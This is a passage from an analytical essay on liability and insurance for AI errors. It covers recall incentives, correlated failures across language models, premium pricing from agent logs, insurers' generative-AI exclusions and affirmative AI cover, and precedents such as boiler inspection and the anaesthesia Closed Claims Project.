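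V < q·H·[s − a(1 − s)]

Suppose further sales are worth $5 million, the chance that the product is harmful is 50%, H is $20 million and s is 60%. The expected harm from further sales is $6 million, so the manufacturer should stop. If it has already sold half as many units as it still expects to sell, a recall would cost it $5 million in claims. Continuing would bring in $5 million and cost $9 million, a net loss of $4 million, so the manufacturer continues. The distortion grows with the number of past customers, and once they outnumber future ones by three to two, it would never choose a recall.

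A manufacturer that does not want to act on bad news has less reason to look for it. In this example, a study that settled whether the product was harmful would be worth $2.5 million to society but only $1.5 million to the manufacturer. Ben-Shahar assumes strict liability but expects a similar effect under negligence, because a recall makes a jury more likely to decide that selling the product was careless.

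System B's developer could face a severe version of this problem. Suppose it is strictly liable under the third rule and discovers which uses are risky only after hospitals have used B for a year. Suppose too that only one injured patient in ten would ever connect a wrong dose with the software. Flagging the risky uses would prevent 27 errors a year but save the developer only $1.35 million a year, because most of those patients would never have sued. If the announcement led all 27 of the past year's victims to claim, the developer would owe another $12.15 million. It would need nine years of savings to recover that, although the flags are worth $13.3 million a year to society. The developer would not have faced this conflict if it had looked for the risky uses before release, when there were no past victims.

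Two drug withdrawals support the first half of Ben-Shahar's argument, that recalls attract lawsuits. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company withdrew it in August 2001, although the label already mentioned the risk. Within a year there were close to 15,000 lawsuits. Merck faced thousands of claims soon after it withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004. But many people first learn what injured them from a recall, so a large share of those claims may have been justified.

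There is much less evidence that the fear of claims reduces safety research. Guidant did not tell doctors about a known short-circuiting fault in its defibrillator, but withholding a known fault is different from choosing not to look for one. Merck learned of Vioxx's danger to the heart from a trial testing whether the drug prevented cancer, so the discovery did not depend on a decision to investigate that risk. The effect would be hard to measure directly because outsiders rarely hear about the tests a company decides not to run.

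Ben-Shahar's ideal remedy would make liability for past sales the same whether or not the manufacturer recalled the product. Courts could multiply the damages against firms that did not recall, to make up for the victims who never sued, but they would need to know how many such victims there were and which firms had known of the danger. Ben-Shahar therefore suggests more modest changes, such as limits on using a recall as evidence, and warns that simply raising damages would make firms more reluctant to act.

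Penalties for concealment, like the one Guidant paid, avoid part of this problem because they punish a company for hiding a defect instead of for recalling the product. Ben-Shahar's model assumes that courts cannot find out what a manufacturer privately knew, but AI developers usually keep records of their tests, so these penalties may work better for AI than the model implies. But a developer can escape a penalty for hiding results by never running the test. To prevent that, the law would also have to require testing, and someone would have to decide which tests are worth the cost.

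## Insurability: pricing errors that are uncertain or arrive together

However much testing the law requires, some harmful AI errors will remain that nobody can identify in advance. Insurers can cover unpredictable losses if they can forecast how many will occur and the losses don't all occur at once. A fire insurer, for example, doesn't know which of its customers' houses will burn next year, and if everybody knew, nobody with a safe house would buy a policy. AI errors are harder to insure because their rate is often unknown and thousands of firms may depend on the same model, so one flaw could cause losses at many firms at once.

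### Six tests of insurability

Insurance scholars often judge new risks by eight criteria that Berliner published in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six and applies them to AI. The table shows its ratings for hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact, and for the failure of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many firms build their own products.

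| Criterion | Hallucination | Foundation model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Losses occur by chance | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate how likely and how large losses are | Met | Partly met |
| One policyholder's loss is independent of another's | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss is limited | Met | Not met |
| Buyers will pay a premium that insurers can accept | Met | Not met |
| Policyholders have little power or reason to bring losses about | Met | Met |

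A random error easily meets the first criterion, since nobody chooses when it happens. The last criterion is less certain to be met. A hospital cannot make its supplier's model fail, but insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to test.

The rating for the second criterion looks generous. Leung and colleagues call the size of hallucination losses "at least partially assessable", and they found no insurer selling AI cover that had published how its claims developed. Their probability is no easier to estimate, because showing that an error is rare takes many trials, and the error rate may differ between a hospital and a law firm using the same model.

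A foundation model failure, like a hurricane, can hit many policyholders at once, but insurers have no agreed scale for its severity. A hurricane is an external event whose wind speed gives them a rough measure of the damage to expect. A model may start inventing facts about one kind of request after an update, or a regulator may order it off the market. Either event affects every firm that uses the model at the same time.

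Policy limits only partly solve the problem of very large losses. An insurer can cap each firm's coverage at $1 million, but if it covers 1,000 firms, it may still owe $1 billion in one year. Leung and colleagues think no buyer would pay a premium high enough to cover such a year.

The two columns of the table also overlap. If an update makes a model misstate the doses of one group of drugs, each patient's claim looks like the result of an ordinary hallucination. The insurer may not discover that it has covered a shared failure until the claims arrive together.

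### A portfolio of 1,000 firms

An insurance premium has three parts:

premium = expected loss + loading for uncertainty + expenses

The loading pays the insurer for the risk that claims will exceed the forecast, which it must hold capital to cover. *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992) describes one way to set the loading, as a multiple of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results stray from their average.

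Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of an AI error that costs $1 million. The expected total is $10 million, or $10,000 per firm. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

n · s² · (1 + (n − 1) · r)

where n is the number of firms, s² is the variance of one firm's loss and r is the correlation between any two firms' losses. Here s is about $99,500. If the losses are independent, r is zero and the standard deviation of the total is about $3.1 million, so in most years the insurer pays between $7 million and $13 million. If r is 0.1, the part in brackets rises from 1 to 100.9, and the standard deviation becomes $31.6 million, more than three times the expected total.

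Now suppose the losses are independent but the true rate is unknown and seems equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The expected total is still $10 million. With losses measured in millions of dollars, ordinary chance contributes about 9.9 to the variance. The unknown rate contributes another 25 because it moves the expected total up or down by 5. The standard deviation is the square root of 34.9, or about $5.9 million.

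| Portfolio | Standard deviation per firm, 1,000 firms | Standard deviation per firm, 10,000 firms | Premium per firm, 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses, known rate | $3,100 | $1,000 | $14,600 |
| Independent losses, rate of 0.5% or 1.5% | $5,900 | $5,100 | $16,000 |
| Correlation of 0.1, known rate | $31,600 | $31,500 | $28,800 |

The premiums assume a loading of half a standard deviation and expenses of $3,000 per firm. Insuring more firms helps the insurer a great deal when losses are independent and the rate is known. Otherwise it soon stops helping, because the uncertainty per firm never falls below $5,000 when the rate is unknown, or about $31,500 when losses are correlated.

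An unknown rate is the easier problem, because the insurer can estimate it from claims. In the first year, 1,000 firms should produce about five claims at the lower rate and about 15 at the higher rate, so the insurer would soon have a good idea of which rate applied. It would have to estimate the rate again whenever the developer changed the model.

An insurer can learn much less about a shared failure from past claims. A correlation of 0.1 between firms' losses could mean that about seven firms suffer a loss in each of 99 years out of 100, and about 323 in the remaining year. After ten years with about seven claims each, the insurer might conclude that it was charging too much.

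### How underwriters price an unknown rate

In surveys, insurers add far more for an unknown rate than this calculation suggests. For *Insurer ambiguity and market failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) sent questionnaires to underwriters, who decide whether to accept a risk and at what price. They approached 190 randomly chosen companies and received 171 questionnaires from 43 of them. Some questions concerned a 1% chance of losing $1 million, the same risk that each firm in the portfolio faces.

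Each underwriter priced four versions of a risk. The experts either agreed that the probability of a loss was 1%, or disagreed widely, with 1% as the best estimate. The size of the loss was either known to be $1 million, or somewhere between nothing and $2 million, with $1 million as the best estimate. The expected loss was $10,000 in all four versions, and the underwriters were asked to leave expenses and profit out of their prices.

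| Risk | Both known | Probability disputed | Loss uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak from an underground chemical tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |
| Unnamed risk | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |

A dispute over the probability alone raised the price for both risks by more than half. Only about a fifth of the questionnaires came back, so the exact figures may not represent the industry, but the same pattern appeared among other professionals.

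Hogarth and Kunreuther asked actuaries to price a warranty on a computer part that cost $100 to repair, and 463 gave usable prices. Some were told that breakdowns were independent, and others that if the part failed in one computer, it would fail in all of them. The table shows the average ratio of expected loss to price, so a lower ratio means a higher price.

| | Probability known | Probability disputed |
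|---|---|---|
| Independent breakdowns | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| All computers fail together | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The differences were largest for 100,000 computers that each had a 1% chance of failure and an expected loss of $1. The median price per computer was about $1.05 when breakdowns were independent and the probability was known, and about $11 when all the computers would fail together and experts disagreed about the probability. Each median came from only 14 to 22 actuaries.

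The standard economic theory of choice under risk cannot explain that last price. If either every computer fails or none does, the insurer is taking a single large gamble. Its chance of losing is 1% whether the experts agree on that figure or the insurer averages their differing estimates, so their disagreement should not affect the price. With many independent policies, the disagreement should affect the price, for the same reason as in the portfolio.

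The winner's curse is one sound reason for insurers to charge more when they are unsure of the loss rate. When several insurers estimate an unknown rate, the one with the lowest estimate tends to offer the lowest price and win the customer. Each insurer should therefore suspect that the policies it wins are the ones it has underpriced. Actuaries also have to justify their prices to underwriters, and managers suffer more from their company's bankruptcy than shareholders with money in many firms. But much of the increase seems to be guesswork. Of 70 actuaries who wrote down how they reached their price, 30 calculated the expected loss and then named a higher figure without explaining why.

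Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurance professionals to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires. Prices were lowest when two advisers both put the risk at 1%. They were 25% higher when both advisers gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, and 30% higher when one said 0.5% and the other 2%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so even an insurer with no dislike of ambiguity would charge 25% more than for a 1% risk. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this, but they put the average expected loss at $1,125 instead of $1,250. The earlier surveys avoid the problem because they gave everyone the same best estimate.

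Insurers sometimes refuse to quote at all. Underwriters at reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, told Kunreuther and colleagues that they would usually cover a risk on which experts disagreed, perhaps at a higher price. They tended to decline if they suspected that somebody was missing an important fact. An AI developer that keeps its test results secret may therefore find it harder to get insurance than one that publishes results on which experts disagree.

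### Liability rules as a way to spread uncertainty

Uncertainty burdens developers and patients as well as insurers. The injurer bears it under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence if the injurer took due care. *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (Franzoni, 2015) compares the two rules by who bears the uncertainty.

In Franzoni's model, the burden of an uncertain loss grows with the square of its size. Suppose ten people each face the same chance of losing $10,000, and either all of them lose or none does. A firm that had to compensate them would face a single loss of $100,000. Its burden would be a hundred times that of a $10,000 loss, and ten times the ten people's combined burden. If the ten losses are independent, they rarely happen together, and moving them to the firm does not increase the total burden.

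With fully compensatory damages, strict liability spreads uncertainty better than negligence when

Ψᵢ < Ψᵥ / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

where n is the number of victims and r is the correlation between their losses. Ψᵢ and Ψᵥ measure how costly uncertainty about one victim's loss is to the injurer and to the victim. Each combines a dislike of risk with a dislike of not knowing the probability. The divisor is the same term that enlarged the variance of the insurer's portfolio. With 1,000 victims and a correlation of 0.1, the injurer would have to find uncertainty about 101 times less costly than the victims do.

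Franzoni concludes that strict liability is better when harms are uncorrelated and victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the injurer. If both sides dislike it equally, strict liability is only a little better, and its advantage is that courts can set damages slightly below the full loss so that the two sides share the uncertainty. Negligence is better when harms are correlated and there are many victims. These results hold even if the parties can buy insurance from a company that itself dislikes uncertainty. They also support the law's stricter treatment of manufacturing defects, which tend to cause scattered injuries, than of design defects, which affect a whole product line.

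A large developer could easily meet the requirement of 101 to one if, as economists often assume, people's dislike of a given loss falls in proportion to their wealth. A developer worth $10 billion would then mind a $10,000 loss 100,000 times less than a patient with $100,000 would, so strict liability could still spread the uncertainty better. A start-up worth $2 million would mind it only 20 times less, which is not enough. Franzoni's formulas are approximations for small losses, so they are a poor guide to errors that kill people or bankrupt firms. They also leave out the cost of lawsuits.

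### Whether AI models fail together

Two hospitals that use the same letter-writing model share its error rate, but their losses are not necessarily correlated. If a random choice of words puts a wrong digit in one letter, that error has no effect on the next letter. An insurer that knows the rate can treat such errors much like house fires. But losses arrive together if an update raises the rate everywhere, or if all hospitals start prescribing a new drug whose name the model confuses with another.

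Firms can reduce the danger by relying on more than one developer, which Leung and colleagues count among the measures already available. This works only if different developers' models fail at different times. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

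Insurers care more about whether two models are wrong on the same occasion than whether they give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they simulated hiring. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with only about 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Many of the applicants without interviews may have been weak candidates, but anyone the models wrongly rejected had few other employers to try.

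Looking at models two at a time can also understate the risk that all of them fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compares 67 leading models. On open-ended mathematics and coding problems, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs implied. On multiple-choice questions this almost never happened, even when the questions had the same content as open-ended ones.

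The insurer's variance formula has the same limitation, because it uses only the correlation between pairs of firms. In the portfolio of 1,000 firms, a correlation of 0.1 could reflect either a shared failure that costs $147 million one year in 20 or one that costs $713 million one year in 500. The standard deviation is $31.6 million in both cases, but an insurer with $200 million in reserve would survive only the smaller failure.

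Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will share errors. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a file-compression program. If two answers compress unusually well together, allowing for their length and the characters they contain, they share some structure. Pairs of models with less shared structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation was a modest −0.22. Differences in what the answers meant were not associated with any further reduction in shared errors. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity by this method gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

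An insurer could run such a test without access to any model's internals. But it could not use the results as r in its formula, because all models in a benchmark answer the same questions, while policyholders deal with different patients and contracts. Benchmark errors are also common, whereas the errors that lead to large claims may occur once in 100,000 uses.

The evidence therefore supports different liability rules for different causes of error. Errors from random word choice are probably close to uncorrelated across firms, even those using the same model, and Franzoni's analysis favours strict liability for them. Flaws that a model repeats can injure many people at once, which favours negligence unless the developer is very rich. Changing suppliers protects less against such flaws than one would expect from the number of companies in the market.

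Franzoni notes that a change in the law can also link claims even when the harms are unrelated. For example, if a high court ruled that every wrong dose in an AI-written letter is a manufacturing defect, thousands of unrelated errors could become valid claims on the same day.

### Pricing an agent from its logs

Insurers have little claims history for AI agents, but agents leave detailed logs. Xu, Dai and colleagues (*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, 2026) propose setting premiums using those logs and information about the customer and the task. The same action can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank's payment system, so they argue that an insurer cannot price an agent from its underlying model alone.

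Their software first sorts each logged action into a type, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The score for irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an agent that only reads files gets a score of zero. Fixed rules combine these scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the claim, L. The premium is

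P = (1 + θ) · E[L] + λ · CVaR₉₅(L)

where E[L] is the expected claim and CVaR₉₅ is the average claim in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses θ and λ, which set the size of the loadings.

In a simulated portfolio, this method had an average pricing error of $569 per task, compared with $17,700 for charging every user of a product the same price. Under the uniform price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. But the researchers' own rules generated the simulated losses, so a method built on those rules was bound to do well. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 loss estimates they reviewed, which shows that the rules are plausible but not that real claims would follow them.

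The logs were much less useful for predicting which tasks would fail. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the score did only modestly better than chance (AUROC 0.64), and a neural network trained on the same kind of logs reached 0.68. Much of the improvement in pricing therefore probably comes from knowing what an agent could damage.

Xu and colleagues also use the score to stop an agent before it acts. The agent pauses for human review when the review is expected to prevent more in claims than it costs. This applies the Hand formula while the agent works. On 1,000 real coding logs with estimated losses attached, such controls lowered the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, whereas an accurate premium alone would only have moved those losses to the insurer.

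The method works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because otherwise its past tasks are a poor guide to its next one. It also does not solve the problem of shared failures. Xu and colleagues show that if a faulty model update can affect every policyholder, some uncertainty remains no matter how many policies the insurer sells.

### Which kind of predictability lowers a premium

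A developer or user that establishes its error rate can get a lower premium without preventing any accidents. In the portfolio, finding out whether the rate was 0.5% or 1.5% would remove about $1,400 of loading per firm on average. The reduction was much larger in the survey by Kunreuther and colleagues, where underwriters charged $9,500 less for the chemical tank when experts agreed on the probability. That is almost as much as the entire expected loss. Measuring is a risk for the firm, though, since its rate may turn out to be the higher one.

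Knowing which uses are risky does not by itself lead to such a reduction. If nobody looked at the flags of System B, the second dosing assistant, an insurer covering all its errors would have to charge at least $15 million a year. The premium could fall only if pharmacists checked the flagged doses and so reduced the harm.

The insurer first has to know that the pharmacists are checking. Over a million uses, a drop from 30 claims to three would be obvious within a year. But a hospital with 10,000 uses a year would expect a claim only once every three or four years even without checks, so the insurer would need many years of that hospital's claims data to tell whether its pharmacists were checking.

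An insurer may prefer errors that nobody can predict individually. Suppose two models each cause an average of ten claims a year. One errs at random, so its yearly total has a standard deviation of about three claims. The other errs only when the national system of drug names changes, which happens about once a decade and leads to 100 claims, so its standard deviation is 30. The second model's errors are more predictable, and hospitals could avoid most of them by preparing, but until they do, that model costs more to insure.

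## Insurers as regulators: exclusions, new policies and safety conditions

If a change in drug names is likely to confuse a hospital's AI model, the hospital's insurer could require the hospital to plan for the change, and refuse cover or charge more if it doesn't. Scholars call this regulation by insurance, because the insurer sets and enforces safety rules much as a government agency would. Insurers have hardly begun to do this for AI. Most either say nothing about AI in their policies or have started to exclude it, while a few specialists sell cover for it.

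### Policies that never mention AI

A business facing a claim over an AI error would usually turn first to its ordinary policies. Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance covers a firm that injures people, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers mistakes in a firm's work, and cyber insurance covers hacking and data breaches. If a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay for AI losses it never considered, which is known as silent cover.

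Silent cover gives nobody a reason to be careful with AI, because an insurer that has not asked about AI charges a hospital the same whether it uses System A, System B or neither. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of the risk from AI agents falls under such policies, where nobody has priced it. They cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

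*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) recounts how insurers discovered about twenty years ago that their ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. They responded with exclusions, and a separate market in cyber insurance grew up. Lyons sees the same thing happening with AI, only faster.

### Three exclusions for generative AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability policies are based on. In January 2026 it introduced three endorsements, which are amendments that insurers can choose to add to a policy.

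| Form | Policy it amends | Harm it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation, so CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could leave a concert promoter without cover if it published a false AI-written claim about a fiddler. Products and completed operations insurance covers harm from goods a firm has sold or work it has finished, so CG 35 08 matters most to manufacturers and contractors.

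The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and that can create content or responses, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big “I”, an association of insurance agents. A model that writes discharge letters clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether a program that only estimates the chance of cancer creates a "response".

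The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion, which it calls absolute, for E&O policies and policies that protect directors and officers. The exclusion's definition of AI, quoted in Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, includes systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the exclusion would apply to the cancer program too.

The ISO forms do not amend medical malpractice policies, which usually pay when a patient sues over a wrong dose. Where an exclusion does apply, a firm loses the same cover however rarely its model errs and whether or not anyone checks the model's work.

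### Filing an exclusion and using it

American insurers usually have to file new policy wording with each state's regulator. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from zero in mid-2025. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 of these were already in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one record.

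These figures count filings, and an exclusion "in force" is one that an insurer is allowed to use. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warns that insurers often file forms to keep their options open and then apply them only to customers they consider risky. AIG told the Financial Times in November 2025 that it had no plans to use the exclusions it had filed. In a July 2026 Claims Journal interview, which Carrier Management republished, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The filings therefore do not prove the claim in the title of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

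Many of the largest insurers, including Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG, had filed AI exclusions by April 2026, using either the ISO forms or their own versions. Liberty Mutual and AXA together made almost 28% of the generative AI filings that the data firm Insuraviews examined between January and late April. About 40% of those exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only once a firm's main policy has reached its limit.

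Regulators have rarely objected. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reports that they approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Insuraviews found that they had approved about 41% of all such filings and rejected less than 1%, so most of the rest were presumably still pending. Regulators' reasons for rejecting forms included overly broad wording and a missing definition of generative AI.

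Silent cover also persists. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, September 2026) reported that most insurers still did not mention AI in their policies.

### What "arising out of" may include

All three ISO forms exclude harm "arising out of" generative AI, and how much cover they remove depends on how courts read those words. For example, a builder might use AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributed to harm and someone sued over the job, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

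An insurer may be able to apply an AI exclusion even when a person has checked the AI's work. In *What construction companies should know*, the insurance broker Gallagher gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing with an error that leads to a structural failure. Gallagher says the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even though the builder's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing. By the same argument, a firm that reviews AI work carefully could lose its cover just like a firm that doesn't review it.

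Insurers can point to court decisions about other exclusions. In *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance Co. v. Creative Housing* (1996), the victim of an attack in a building sued the owner for poor security. The owner's policy excluded claims "based on" assault. New York's highest court held that the exclusion applied because there would have been no claim without the assault. It saw no significant difference between "based on" and "arising out of". An insurer could similarly argue that an AI exclusion applies to a claim about careless supervision of an AI system, because the claim would not exist without the AI.

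Policyholders also have good arguments. Jones Day, a law firm that advises policyholders, points out that courts expect insurers to write exclusions clearly, and that courts read exclusions narrowly, in favour of cover. Fenwick, another law firm, writes in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that whether a policy covers a claim has usually depended on the legal nature of the claim, not the technology involved. No leading case had settled the meaning of the AI exclusions by July 2026, according to Alana McMullin, a lawyer who also spoke to Claims Journal.

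The exclusions may also discourage firms from keeping the records they need to find out where their models fail. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. If a firm logs every document its model helped to write, the insurer can use that log as proof.

### Policies that promise to pay for AI errors

Other insurers sell affirmative cover, which expressly promises to pay for stated AI losses. The table relies on the sellers' own statements in Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, announcements by Armilla (2026) and its partner Chaucer, and an interview with Mosaic in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*.

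| Seller | What leads to payment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model performs worse than agreed, or someone sues over its errors, depending on the policy | Varies by contract |
| Mosaic, with Munich Re | A model misses the accuracy its vendor promised a customer | €15 million |
| Armilla, with Chaucer and other Lloyd's insurers | Someone sues over a hallucination, a decline in performance or another failure | $25 million per organisation |

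PYMNTS reports that standalone AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums of a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. But contractors may struggle to replace the cover they lose. Trades Coverage found no standalone product for them from state-licensed ("admitted") insurers.

Sellers of AI insurance differ in how closely they examine a model. Munich Re looks at how the developer trained and updates it, then uses records of past performance to estimate how likely it is to underperform. Testudo, a start-up that planned to sell through Lloyd's from late 2025, promised customers they would face no "invasive, time-consuming audits". It covers firms that use other companies' generative AI and excludes developers. A hospital can buy this kind of policy with little effort, but an insurer that does not examine the model cannot reward the hospital for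 choosing a better one.

Liability policies also do little for victims of random errors. A hospital that uses System A with reasonable care owes its ten injured patients nothing, so its insurer would pay only for the hospital's legal defense.

### Contracts that pay when a model misses its target

Some of Munich Re's policies pay whether or not anyone is at fault. In Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re’s Michael Berger*, Berger explained that the company can pay for each error, or only once an error rate crosses an agreed threshold, whatever the reason. An AI vendor can use such a policy to back a guarantee to its customers. Mosaic's examples of such guarantees are a property valuation within 10% of the sale price, a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects, and a fraud detector that catches 98% of fraudulent payments.

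Munich Re launched this cover in 2018 and found few buyers at first (Banham 2022, *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*). Vendors may need it because ordinary technology policies often exclude promises made in a contract, according to Armilla's *AI Insurance*, though Armilla sells an alternative to those policies.

Suppose a vendor sells a fraud detector to a customer that receives 10,000 fraudulent payments a year, each costing the customer $500 if the detector misses it. The vendor promises that the detector will miss no more than 2%, or 200 payments, and the insurer pays $500 for every miss above that number.

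| What the insurer knows about the miss rate | Average misses above 200 | Average payout |
|---|---|---|
| It is 1.5% | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| It is 1.5%, with a 5% chance of rising to 3% for the year | 5 | $2,500 |
| It is 2% | About 6 | About $2,800 |
| It is equally likely to be 1.5% or 3% | 50 | $25,000 |
| It is 3% | 100 | $50,000 |

A vendor whose detector has a true miss rate of 1.5% would pay a premium based on $25,000 if it could not prove that rate, and almost nothing if it could. These contracts therefore reward predictable error rates, and they also reward stable ones. Slides for the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe how a model can decline when the cases it receives change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when the right answers change, as when fraudsters adopt a new method.

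The same contract gives the vendor no reason to make it predictable which cases the system will get wrong. Suppose all 150 misses of a 1.5% detector involve gift cards. A customer who knew this could check gift-card payments by hand. But 150 misses are within what the vendor promised, so neither the vendor nor the insurer would save anything by telling the customer.

The guarantee might even make such patterns harder to find, because it could lead customers to skip trials that can reveal which of their own cases go wrong. Munich Re advertises it as a way to avoid long trials before a customer buys, and asks why anyone would run them "when the outcome is insured". A hospital that skipped the trial might be paid for a speech-to-text program's errors without learning that nearly all of them involved patients who spoke the local dialect.

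A guaranteed error rate is also a poor fit for rare errors, because payment would depend largely on luck. Suppose a hospital used System A 100,000 times a year, and the developer promised no more than one harmful error a year. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the hospital would still see two or more errors in 26% of years. If the rate doubled, the hospital would still see no more than one error, and so receive nothing, in 41% of years. Munich Re describes its AI insurance as suited to frequent errors that each cost little.

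For rare and serious errors, a policy that pays for each error makes more sense, but the insurer must decide what counts as an error. In an example from Munich Re's *aiSelf*, a bank uses its own model to value houses before lending, and Munich Re pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. Someone therefore has to work out how a human would have valued the house. Some errors, such as a missed tumour, may also go unnoticed for years.

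### Boilers, electrical goods and anaesthesia

Supporters of AI insurance expect it to make AI safer as well as pay for losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that firms will adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and that those practices will then become industry standards. Three precedents give this argument some support.

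The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after boilers on the steamboat Sultana exploded and killed more than a thousand people. It inspected the boilers it insured, so it could find corroded plates before they burst. Such inspections make failures predictable case by case, because the inspector can identify which boiler is dangerous.

Boilers continued to explode after Hartford Steam Boiler began insuring and inspecting them. In 1905 a boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded, killing 58 people. The probable cause was a crack where two plates overlapped, which an ordinary inspection could not reveal. Massachusetts then introduced rules for building boilers, and American engineers published a national code about a decade after the explosion. Boilers did become much safer, but better steel, the codes and the inspections all helped,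 so it is hard to say how much the insurer contributed. Munich Re, which sells the AI insurance product aiSure, now owns Hartford Steam Boiler.

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Its engineers tested samples of products such as wires and switches, and makers could put its label on designs that passed. Testing designs this way makes failures rarer without anyone having to predict which switch will fail. As with boilers, the effect of the testing on fires is hard to separate from the effects of electrical codes and better materials.

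The Closed Claims Project is the closest precedent for using insurance claims to learn where AI fails. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting malpractice claims from insurers' files after the cases had ended. In 1990 Caplan and colleagues reported that 34% of 1,541 claims involved breathing problems, and that 85% of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. No single hospital would have seen enough accidents to notice the pattern. The finding strengthened the case for devices that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath, which warn the anaesthetist while a patient is in danger.

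Trout and colleagues say the project's best practices helped to reduce deaths sharply, but the project's own data are less clear. In 2006 Cheney and colleagues found that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell between 1975 and 2000, but that the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the new monitors. However, breathing problems caused a smaller share of those injuries after the monitors arrived. Claims are an incomplete record, since most injured patients never sue and nobody knows how many operations went well.

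Boilers and anaesthesia also changed slowly enough that people could use old failures to understand new ones. An AI developer may replace a model several times before the first lawsuit over the original ends.

### Why insurers often regulate badly

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American insurance scholars, argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such successes are less common than enthusiasts believe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarises the failures sceptics point to. Insurers underprice risks to win customers, fail to work together, and do too little about the carelessness that insurance encourages. Some have helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

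Competition explains part of this. Suppose a study of where medical models fail would cost $3 million and prevent $10 million of claims across the market. An insurer with a tenth of the market would not pay for the study, because it would save only $1 million and its competitors could use the results for free. Underwriters Laboratories and the Closed Claims Project avoided this problem because many insurers or doctors shared the work.

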